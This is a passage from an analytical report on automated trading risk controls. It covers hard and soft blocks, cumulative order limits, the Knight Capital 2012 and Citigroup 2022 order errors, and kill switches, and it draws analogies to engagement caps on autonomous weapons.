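In ESMA's view, a limit is not a hard block if the trader or trading desk can lift it, or if a third party's consent is enough to lift it without a thorough review of the settings first. Any change to the settings should involve the firm's risk management and compliance staff. Traders must also not get around the block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm, so that nobody can enter an order above them.

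This last recommendation conflicts somewhat with the reason for keeping the limit separate from the trading program. A limit written into the algorithm is harder for a trader to evade, but it can fail along with the algorithm. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping a second check outside the algorithm. ESMA similarly requires firms that give clients electronic access to a market to run their own checks on every order, separate from any the client runs.

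Soft blocks have the opposite weakness, because people who see many warnings learn to dismiss them. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and that several warnings in a row should alert the staff who monitor trading. It allows trading desks or individual traders to choose their own soft-block thresholds if they have been trained.

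ESMA also addresses the gap that the SEC's rule leaves when a firm trades for itself. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must both monitor the trading. The head of the trading desk does not count as independent, and neither does the IT department, which ESMA considers to lack the power and procedures to challenge a trader. A comparable military arrangement would give control of the cap to an officer who does not report to the commander running the attack.

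A military cap could use both kinds of block. The battery with permission for twelve engagements might warn its crew after the ninth and refuse to fire after the twelfth. The warning would give the commander time to request a renewal before the battery reached its limit, which would reduce the pressure to approve it without checking what the first nine had hit.

### Parent orders and the sum of their pieces

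When a firm splits a parent order into child orders, checking each child order separately misses errors in their total. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the volume or value of both the parent order and each child order. Firms must also compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order.

These checks catch different errors. If a fund sells 50,000 shares in pieces of 500, a broker's limit of 1,000 shares per order won't block any of them.

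- A trader types 500,000 instead of 50,000. Each piece of 500 passes, and the running total never exceeds the parent order, because the parent order itself is wrong. Only a limit on the parent order would stop it.
- The program cuts the order badly and sends one piece of 20,000 shares. The parent order is correct and the running total is below 50,000, but the limit on each child order catches the mistake.
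- The program fails to register that its orders have traded, and keeps sending more. The parent order is correct and every piece is the right size. The running total stops the program after 100 pieces, when it has sold the 50,000 shares it was supposed to sell.

ESMA gives the third error, a loop in the program, as the reason for the cumulative check. The check works only if its count doesn't come from the faulty part of the program. If the check and the faulty part both rely on the same record of completed trades, and that record has stopped updating, the running total will also be wrong. Counting orders sent would avoid this, but the count must allow for cancellations, because a program that cancels an unsold piece and offers it again at a new price has not increased the amount it might sell.

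An autonomous weapon could get into a similar loop. Suppose a commander assigns it five vehicles to attack, and its sensors fail to detect that the ones it has hit are out of action. It would keep attacking them, and each attack would look normal by itself. A limit on total attacks that scales with the number of vehicles assigned, say eight attacks for five vehicles, would stop the loop. But if the commander had assigned fifty vehicles by mistake, that limit would rise to eighty, and only a separate limit on mission size would help.

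Prices drift much as quantities do. A typical price check rejects an order that is too far from the current price, but a large sale lowers that price as it proceeds. If each order may be up to 3 percent below the last trade, ten successive orders could push the price down by about 26 percent and still pass the check. CME's price check on the E-mini in 2010 also measured from the last trade. One remedy is to compare later child orders with the price at the time of the first, so that the check captures their combined effect. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide to the SEC's rule from the industry body that oversees U.S. brokers, lists this as an effective practice.

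### What FINRA found in its 2026 report

That guide is a chapter of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which also lists the failures FINRA found at brokers. Fifteen years after the SEC adopted the rule, some brokers still had no reasonable limits on orders, credit or capital. Others had limits that made no sense for their business, and others could not explain how they had chosen theirs. FINRA does not report how many brokers had each problem, so the list shows how these controls fail but not how often.

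Some brokers ran separate control systems and never added up the results. FINRA's example is a broker that failed to notice excessive messages from one customer because they were spread over different ports (connections to a venue) and different venues. The same mistake can defeat an exposure limit. If a broker means to limit a customer to $10 million but enters that figure at each of four exchanges, the customer can reach $40 million.

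The SEC's staff had described a simple solution in 2014, which is to divide the total into smaller limits that add up to it. With a limit of $2.5 million at each of the four exchanges, the customer cannot exceed $10 million, even if the four systems share no information. This is less flexible, because an order for $3 million at one exchange would fail even if the customer had done nothing at the others. A commander could divide a cap on engagements among several launchers in the same way. Each launcher could then enforce its share without contacting the rest, but one might run out while another still had some left.

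Other brokers raised a customer's limit for the day and did not lower it again. Some had no procedure for approving such increases, or kept no record of the reason. If a broker raises a limit from $10 million to $30 million for one large trade and nobody reverses the change, a faulty program the following month can do three times as much damage before the check stops it. The SEC's staff allow a broker to raise a limit even after a customer has reached it, if the broker follows its procedures and documents the reason. FINRA recommends that firms have a process for restoring the original limits and test any automatic system they use to do this. For a military cap, the equivalent would be a temporary increase that expires at a set time unless someone approves it again.

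FINRA also found brokers that left certain types of order out of their price checks, including some that traders deliberately price aggressively. Excluding aggressively priced orders is tempting because they are more likely to trigger false alarms, but a faulty program can then exceed the limit by sending orders of an unchecked type. Some brokers relied on a vendor's or an exchange's controls without understanding how they worked. In some cases they let the exchange set the thresholds, although the rule makes the broker responsible for setting them.

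Soft blocks need their own supervision. FINRA advises brokers to have staff record why they released an order after a warning, and to have a supervisor review those reasons separately. TD Securities (USA) lacked a proper system for this until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The exchange also found that the firm had set one of its volume controls too high to complement its single-order limits effectively. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently an account of the same settlement, adds that a predecessor firm had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically. A client could have entered an order at a price that passed the check, then changed it to one that the check would have rejected.

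## Knight Capital, 2012: an order router that no limit could stop

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, carried out about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares in 2012. On the morning of 1 August, about a year after the market access rule began to apply to Knight, a fault turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

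### Old code on the eighth server

The fault was in SMARS, the router that split Knight's parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS accounted for roughly 1 percent or more of U.S. share trading.

The router once used a function called Power Peg. As Power Peg sent out child orders, a counter added up the shares traded so that the function would stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg with no way to stop, and nobody noticed because Knight did not retest code it no longer used.

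In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. New code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse the flag that had once switched it on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. Installing in stages probably could not have exposed the mistake, because the exchange's program had not yet begun.

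On 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

By the time Knight stopped it, the router had traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them and was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It first announced trading losses of $440 million, then later raised the figure to $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. Within a week of the incident, Knight had to raise $400 million in new capital.

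### Checks on the wrong side of the router

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customer orders internally, all before orders reached SMARS, its router. These checks correctly passed 212 ordinary retail orders. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it, so those 212 parent orders produced an average of nearly 19,000 trades each without another check.

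Knight did have one control on child orders, which kept their prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price when the parent order reached the router. But Knight did not apply this cap to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

The unwanted trades collected in the 33 Account, where Knight held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. The account had a gross limit of $2 million, which counted both shares owned and shares sold short. But no software connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued after the account passed it. Knight's other position limits covered only some trading groups and left out open orders, and it had no automatic firm-wide limit. Knight knew how to build an automatic limit, since certain strategies in one trading group shut down when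 their losses passed a set amount.

### Staff who could see the trades but not the cause

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Some flagged orders for early trading had reached the router, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the open that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

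When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account on a monitoring tool called PMON. PMON displayed positions but not limits, so a viewer had to know the $2 million limit to realise that the account had passed it. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

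They also heard from the New York Stock Exchange. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too. The attempt was understandable, since the new code seemed the most likely cause. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders before anyone found the cause.

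The market access rule required controls that would have prevented much of this, and Knight had reviewed its compliance before the rule took effect. But Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and Knight made fixes only to that system. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he did not notice. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule, SEC official Daniel Hawke advised brokers to ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

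### What an enforced $2 million limit would have done

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion). If they built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit able to stop the router would have tripped in less than a second.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how other limits would have performed. The last column estimates the loss on each smaller position from Knight's actual loss of about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted position.

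| Limit that stops the router | Time until it trips | Unwanted position by then | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, adding long and short positions | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 100 trades for each parent order | 14 seconds | $35 million | $2.4 million |
| $2 million, subtracting short positions from long | 15 seconds | $38 million | $2.6 million |
| $100 million, adding long and short positions | 41 seconds | $100 million | $6.9 million |

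The exact limit matters little, since a limit fifty times as high as the one Knight chose would still have avoided more than 98 percent of the loss. The estimated losses under these limits are probably too high, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

The positions built up unevenly. A New York Times analysis, described by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, found that total volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third, with the widest gap at 9:58. The fault seems to have started slowly. But even if positions had at first grown at a hundredth of the average rate, about $25,000 a second, they would have reached $2 million in 80 seconds.

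A position limit would also have missed some of the harm. Nanex, a market data firm, found a trading pattern in shares of the energy company Exelon. International Business Times described it as buying at the higher quoted price and almost immediately selling at the lower one, about 40 times a second. As with CME's account limits, a program can lose money on such round trips without reaching a position limit. Knight's final positions were so large that these round trips cannot have been its only problem.

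Enforcing the limit would also have caused problems. If the 33 Account came close to $2 million on ordinary days, an automatic stop would sometimes have interrupted healthy trading, and Knight would have had to raise the limit. Knight would also have had to decide what to stop, because the account held trades from several sources. The software would have had to trace them to SMARS or shut down much of a firm that handled a tenth of the market.

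### Whether a rate limit would have been enough

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a limit on the number of orders sent in a given time, position limits, loss limits and a kill switch. Whether a rate limit alone would have worked depends on how far Knight's order rate on 1 August exceeded its normal rate.

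According to Mondo Visione's *U.S. Equities Market Share*, 128 billion U.S. shares were traded in July 2012, or about 6.1 billion on each of 21 trading days. The router normally handled about 1 percent of that, which is 61 million shares a day, or 2,600 a second. On 1 August its faulty orders resulted in trades of about 147,000 shares a second, about 56 times its normal rate. If its normal share had been 3 percent, the ratio would still have been about 19.

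The difference was much smaller for Knight as a whole. A tenth of the market is about 610 million shares a day, and IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 725 million, so Knight normally traded between 26,000 and 31,000 shares a second. With the faulty orders added, it traded at six or seven times its normal rate. Trading is usually busiest just after the open, so a firm would want a generous margin then. A rate limit set at ten times the average would have tripped if Knight had applied it to the router, but not if it had applied it to the whole firm.

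A limit on messages could have missed the fault. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 1,480 a second, spread over many stocks and several exchanges. CME's current throttle accepts 500 new orders a second on each session, so a router sending one order per trade could sustain that rate over three sessions without any rejections.

A throttle that tripped would only have slowed the losses unless it also disconnected the router. Capped at ten times its normal pace, the router could still have traded about 70 million shares in 45 minutes, and Knight would have lost about $80 million if losses fell in proportion. A rate limit could therefore have caught this fault only if Knight had set it relative to the router's own normal volume and made it stop the router outright. Even that limit would have missed a slower fault, whereas an exposure limit catches both fast and slow ones. One exchange told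 the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway program if prices moved sharply, but not if the program built up its position slowly.

### After the last component that can multiply actions

Knight's order router, SMARS, received 212 orders and sent out millions. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control "immediately prior to the submission of orders", after the router had finished dividing them. A limit has to sit after the last component that can turn one action into many, because an earlier limit counts only the instructions.

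A limit placed directly behind the router would still have needed to keep a running total, either of Knight's exposure or of the shares traded for each parent order. The average trade was for about 99 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have passed almost all of them. Power Peg's original counter had tracked the shares traded for each parent order, but it was part of the router's own code, and Knight accidentally disabled it while changing that code.

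FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) advises firms to compare their own records continually with a separate report of trades that comes directly from the exchange. That report would be a more robust source for such a count, because a counter fed by it would have kept working whatever Knight did to the router's code. Software that used the report to measure exposure would still have to add open orders.

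Orders reach an exchange only after passing through all of the broker's own systems, but the exchanges' existing halts did not stop Knight. The Industry Working Group (2012), made up of exchanges, trading firms and other market bodies, told the SEC in a letter that September that circuit breakers had not halted the trading because prices "did not dislocate significantly". This seems to conflict with the SEC's finding that prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the volume. Both could be true if most of those moves were gradual, since a breaker that compares prices over a few minutes can miss a slow drift.

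The group proposed that each exchange track a measure it called peak net notional exposure. The exchange would net a firm's purchases and sales within each stock, then add up the sizes of the resulting positions without letting a short position in one stock cancel a long position in another. A firm that is $600 long in one stock and $400 short in another has an exposure of $1,000. Knight's exposure by this measure was the full $6.65 billion, whereas subtracting its short positions from its long ones would have left only $350 million. The exchange would warn the firm as it neared its limit, shut down its trading session at the limit, and reopen it only after an authorised person at the firm confirmed by voice.

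The group said preliminary data indicated that this would have helped in recent events, but its letter gives no figures. The approach has two likely weaknesses. Each exchange would see only the trades on its own market. A firm that received a warning could also raise its own limit, which is risky when its staff, like Knight's that morning, do not understand what they are seeing.

Many trading firms now place their controls roughly where the SEC wanted Knight's. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covers ten firms, found that many ran pre-trade checks on an internal server, and that an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's gateway. At some firms, though, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls.

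A military cap likewise needs to count each weapon release, because earlier counts miss repeated attacks. Suppose a commander approves ten missions, planning software assigns three drones to each, and some drones keep attacking targets they have already hit. The count would be ten under a cap on missions and thirty under a cap on assignments, however many times the drones attacked.

But that point is on board each drone, and no drone has data on what the other twenty-nine have done. The commander would have to divide the overall cap among them, as a broker can divide one limit among several exchanges. A limit inside Knight's router would also have had to be divided, because the router ran on eight servers.

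## Citigroup, 2022: limits that were present but set wrongly

Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not stop any orders because no software connected it to the router. Citigroup's London trading arm had working limits at several points between its traders and the exchanges. On 2 May 2022 a trader there tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. The limits held back nearly all of the orders, but Citi still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes while prices fell across Europe.

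Two British regulators investigated, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the orders at each control. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier warnings and accidents. Citi settled with both regulators and, according to the FCA, did not dispute the FCA's findings.

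### A value typed into the quantity box

A client wanted to sell futures on a global share index. Citi would take the other side and lose money if the shares fell, so a trader set out to sell some European shares as a hedge. A spreadsheet tool that could have listed the shares to sell was unavailable that morning. At 8:54 a.m. London time, the trader entered the sale directly into Citi's order management system as a basket, a group of orders that covers every share in an index.

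The entry screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 sell orders in 13 countries with a total notional value of $444 billion.

By 8:56 the trader had clicked through two pop-up boxes, and the surviving orders went to Citi's algorithmic trading system. The FCA's figures account for the whole basket:

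| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order management system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them on entry | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still live when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citi sold the shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

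The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads each parent order over the day in line with the share's usual trading pattern. This choice limited the damage, although nobody had intended it as a safeguard. Only the child orders released so far reached the market, not the full $189 billion that had entered the algorithm.

The 242 suspensions came from four controls. The notices do not include a full breakdown by control, but the PRA counts 234 alerts for suspensions triggered by the message rate, and the FCA attributes eight suspensions to a limit on price moves. Those figures add up to 242, so the message-rate limit probably caused nearly all the suspensions. A throttle does not measure order size, but splitting such enormous parent orders into child orders may have raised the message rate. The suspended orders stayed frozen until someone released them, so inattention at the monitoring desk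 did not restart them.

In all, 99.7 percent of the basket never traded. That figure overstates how well the limits worked, because the basket was so large that most of it could hardly have found buyers anyway. Citi still sold 24 times what the trader had intended, and another $24.6 billion was free to trade when the trader cancelled the order.

The index the trader had selected fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. Fortune (2022) put the loss in market value at €300 billion at its peak, more than 200 times the value of the shares Citi sold. Both regulators say only that the sale "coincided with" the fall, and other traders presumably sold too as prices dropped. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange, where the fall began, refused to cancel the trades because its systems had worked normally, and Citi lost $48 million.

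### A limit on each item and none on the basket

The hard blocks in the order management system applied to each order in a basket separately, stopping any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the erroneous basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so 291 of the 349 orders passed. Under the value limit alone, a basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without triggering a block.

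Citi's London desk had only a soft block on the basket's total value, set at $100 million. The equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citi never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled every order.

A limit on each order based on the share's trading volume would also have worked. Citi had a hard block on any order larger than 95 percent of the share's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. According to the FCA, the block would have stopped all 349 orders if it had applied to them. The $2 billion limit did not depend on trading volume, so it allowed a $1 billion order even in a share that rarely trades that much in a week.

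Limits on single items are also least likely to stop moderate mistakes. If the trader had entered a basket 50 times too large, worth $2.9 billion, the average order would have been about $8 million. An order could have reached the $2 billion block only if one company's shares made up more than two-thirds of the basket. The trading system would also have been less likely to suspend orders. If nobody had noticed, Citi might have sold $2.9 billion by the end of the day, twice what it sold after the actual, far larger error.

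The Stockholm exchange's safeguards also worked one share at a time. According to BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, trading in a share would halt if its price moved past that share's thresholds, measured from the last trade or the day's opening price. Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges was about five times normal during those eight minutes. A sale spread over hundreds of shares can push down a whole market before many of them reach their own limits.

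A military rule that allowed at most four munitions per target would have the same gap, because a planning system could comply with it while recommending strikes on 300 targets in an afternoon.

### One click for 646 warnings

The first pop-up listed 711 messages and showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 messages about hard blocks, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings, in both cases without scrolling, and chose to override them.

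Mixing the two kinds of message made the box harder to interpret. A hard-block message reported an order the system had already rejected, while a soft warning required a decision from the trader. A trader who saw the system rejecting some orders might reasonably have assumed that it was handling the problem.

Citi's traders were also used to dismissing this box. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up while selling a $12.5 million basket, and learned only later that a software change had put unwanted price limits on the orders. The trader told Citi that the box appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that incident, Citi's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Citi therefore had evidence well before May 2022 that its soft blocks were weak.

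The large number of warnings made the control weaker. They all had the same cause, so a single line showing the basket's total would have been more useful than hundreds about its parts.

The second, much simpler pop-up gave the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader, whom the Bank of England describes as experienced, clicked "OK". The trader had already checked the basket's size on the entry screen and seen the expected number, which may have made the confirmation seem like a formality.

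### A missing price that looked like a correct answer

The figure that reassured the trader was wrong because a data feed had failed. One field on the entry screen was supposed to show the number of index units multiplied by the index's previous closing price. The feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000 rather than about $444 billion.

The trader expected that figure for a sale of $58 million. The substitute price happened to turn the quantity back into the intended value, so the order looked correct on a check that should have exposed the mistake. Several other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

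The same lack of data weakened the soft block on the basket's total. The block triggered, but it showed the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of a value ("wave notional" was Citi's term for the basket's total value). According to the PRA, this message was at the bottom of the list of 711. If it had been the only message, the trader could at least have seen that the basket's total was unknown.

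Citi's trading system handled missing information more safely than its order management system, which let an order of unknown size continue if the trader agreed. The trading system refused orders it could not process, including seven worth a total of $7 billion, because their data were missing or their markets were closed for the holiday. If a feed fails and the order is sound, a refusal only causes a delay.

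A military cap that depends on an estimate, such as the number of civilians near a target, needs a rule for when the estimate is missing. If the software treats a missing estimate as zero, it will count an attack that nobody has assessed as harmless. The safer rule is to hold the attack until a person supplies the estimate.

### An emergency setting that lasted two years

Citi's trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citi set this limit at 5 percent in January 2015, and staff raised it to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. The decision was defensible at the time, because the old limit would have interrupted many legitimate orders. But nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years, and it was still in place on the morning of the accident.

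Set at 15 percent, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that at 5 percent Citi would have sold significantly less, though neither regulator estimates how much. The tighter setting would not have prevented the accident, because the control acts only after the price has moved. Many shares also probably never moved by 5 percent, since the index as a whole fell only a little over 4 percent.

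The looser limit stayed in force by default. Traders complain every day about a limit that is too tight, but one that is too loose causes no trouble until something else goes wrong. Nobody could have known how long the volatility would last when Citi raised the limit, but a monthly expiry would have forced the bank to decide each month whether to renew it.

Citi reviewed the thresholds on its mandatory controls every year. An outside reviewer later found that the 2021 review had overlooked an incorrectly recorded threshold, and that some controls in the order management system were missing from the records. In another system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. ESMA now says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after certain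 changes, including a change to a threshold.

### Alerts on the wrong desk

A specialist desk normally monitored orders that Citi's own traders sent to its algorithms. The desk's staff were on scheduled leave that day, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the erroneous orders arrived, the desk handed its duties to another that dealt mainly with orders from outside clients and did not usually monitor suspensions on internal ones.

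The covering desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order entering the algorithm, because every order exceeded $25 million. The alerts could be traced to a single desk and trader. The covering desk did not escalate them or the suspensions that followed. Clients were calling about the fall in the market, and the staff rang other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, although the explanation was on their own screen.

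A second team monitored trading independently, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about message-rate suspensions, hiding most of the value involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The throttle's 226 suspensions froze orders without waiting for anyone to read an alert, but no rule stopped the rest of the basket after hundreds of suspensions. A control that cancelled the whole basket after, say, 20 suspensions would have used information Citi already had. Under an action cap, repeated refusals could likewise suspend the whole mission, because they suggest a problem beyond the individual attack.

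Citi had also learned that a lack of alerts could be misleading. In January 2021 it switched off a check in its order router that another system already performed. A software bug also disabled the router's separate checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. The following May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one share and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citi's monitors saw no alert because the check that should have produced it was disabled.

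At 9:07 on 2 May 2022, the trader noticed a problem by accident after opening a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown that Citi held the equivalent of $1.075 billion of shares, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. If the $800 million came entirely from the erroneous basket, Citi sold another $600 million in those three and a half minutes.

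Bloomberg Law's *Citi Trader Made Error Behind Flash Crash in Europe Stocks* (2022) reported Citi's public statement that it had identified the error "within minutes". The statement was accurate, but it was the trader who recognised the error, from a running total of the firm's position. Neither of Citi's monitoring teams, which had been receiving alerts about separate orders, had identified it.

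### Repairs in eleven days

Citi changed its main limits within two weeks:

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on each order's value | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Suspension after a price move | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Hard block on the basket's total | None in London | $4 billion |
| Hard block relative to average daily volume, for orders sent to algorithms | None | 95 percent |

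The last two changes took effect on 13 May, eleven days after the accident, so the missing controls were evidently not hard to build. The PRA had criticised Citi's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Citi had repaired many weaknesses in that time without adding this block. It had also tested its systems one at a time, and never followed a bad order from the entry screen, through an overridden warning, to an exchange. Such a test could have revealed that an order far too large for the market could get through.

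The FCA fined Citi £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that the desks using the London system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block on the basket's total. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined Citi's local company €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders, according to its announcement, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The announcement does not mention the events of 2 May.

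The new $4 billion limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would still allow the $2.9 billion one. Citi could not set the limit close to $58 million because the desk handled much larger trades, including the client's trade of more than $1 billion that morning. The smaller basket would probably pass the other new hard blocks too. It would trigger the $100 million soft block, but stopping it would then depend on the trader heeding the warning.

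## Kill switches, and what can be undone afterwards

When Citigroup's trader finally cancelled the mistaken basket, this removed $24.6 billion of orders that could still have traded, but it did not reverse the sale of the $1.4 billion of shares Citi had already sold. A kill switch works faster than a trader cancelling by hand and covers more orders, but it too can only cancel orders that have not yet traded.

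### Who can press the switch

EU law requires both trading firms and venues to have a kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every venue it uses, including its clients' orders. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. It needs that record to stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone's orders. It must have a written policy on when staff may use the switch, and it must test its emergency arrangements every year.

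Article 18 of the companion regulation for venues, 2017/584, covers the second switch. The European Commission requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's open orders in three situations:

- The member asks, because a technical fault prevents it from deleting the orders itself.
- The order book contains duplicate orders sent by mistake.
- The venue or the financial regulator has suspended the member.

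The member, its clearing firm and the regulator can all ask the venue to suspend the member's access. The clearing house can too, if its rules allow.

The venue's kill switch is valuable because open orders are stored on the venue's computers, so the venue can delete them even if every machine at the trading firm has crashed.

CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes how an administrator can cut off access at three levels: one connection, a whole trading firm, or a clearing firm and all the trading firms that depend on it. A block stays in place until someone lifts it at the level where it was applied, so a trading firm can see a block its clearing firm imposed but cannot remove it. But within a trading firm, any authorised administrator can remove a block that a colleague applied, so one person who thinks the alarm is false can restart the program.

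According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the exchange's switch blocks new orders in under a second but can take longer to cancel waiting ones. It also leaves mass quotes in the market, and it cannot cancel waiting orders during the last 30 seconds before the market opens.

Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* is stricter about who can lift a block, because only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch. But the block also ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment, even if the fault remains. A weapon system should not copy this automatic release. If a commander shut down a battery for firing at the wrong aircraft, a routine restart could return it to automatic fire with the same fault.

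### When the connection drops

A firm that loses its connection to an exchange can't cancel or reprice its orders, which stay in the market. Exchanges therefore offer to cancel them automatically.

CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how the exchange cancels a firm's open orders when it loses contact with the firm's system. The system confirms that it is still connected by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, at an interval the firm chooses. If CME receives nothing for longer than that interval, it sends a test message. If it still has no reply by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. For any order that has traded in the meantime, the firm gets the answer "Too Late to Cancel".

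CME doesn't cancel the orders if the firm has a backup connection it can switch to, or if the firm logs out normally. Orders that the firm meant to last beyond the day also stay in place after a lost connection, although CME's kill switch would cancel them.

Cboe cancels a firm's orders after the firm's connection has been silent for two consecutive intervals. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* recommends a five-second interval for firms with fast, reliable connections, so their orders can go unattended for about ten seconds. A firm with a poor connection needs a longer interval, or brief network delays will repeatedly cancel orders it still wants.

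In the EU, venues must require their members to test this function before using a new trading system or making a substantial change to an existing one.

### The position that remains

A kill switch cancels open orders but does not unwind positions already acquired. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its faulty router, and if staff had used a kill switch when they stopped the router, all $6.65 billion of unwanted positions would have remained.

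A kill switch can make it harder to get rid of a position. CME's kill switch blocks every message on the affected connections except those that keep the connections open, so it also blocks orders that would reduce the firm's holdings. The firm needs another connection or another broker to sell what the faulty program bought.

Stopping was still clearly the right choice for Knight. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute the router ran. Once the router stopped, Knight's long and short positions nearly balanced, so a 1 percent move in all share prices would have changed their combined value by only about $3.5 million. Individual shares could move much more, especially those Knight's own buying had pushed up. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that the losses seemed to come from selling those overvalued shares at lower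 prices. But the positions had stopped growing, and people could decide how to sell them.

Stopping a program partway through a trade can also create a new risk. Suppose a program buys shares and then sells futures to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If it stops after buying the shares, the firm owns them without that protection. The European Commission therefore requires firms to have separate arrangements for managing their remaining positions and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

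### Which of Knight's trades stood

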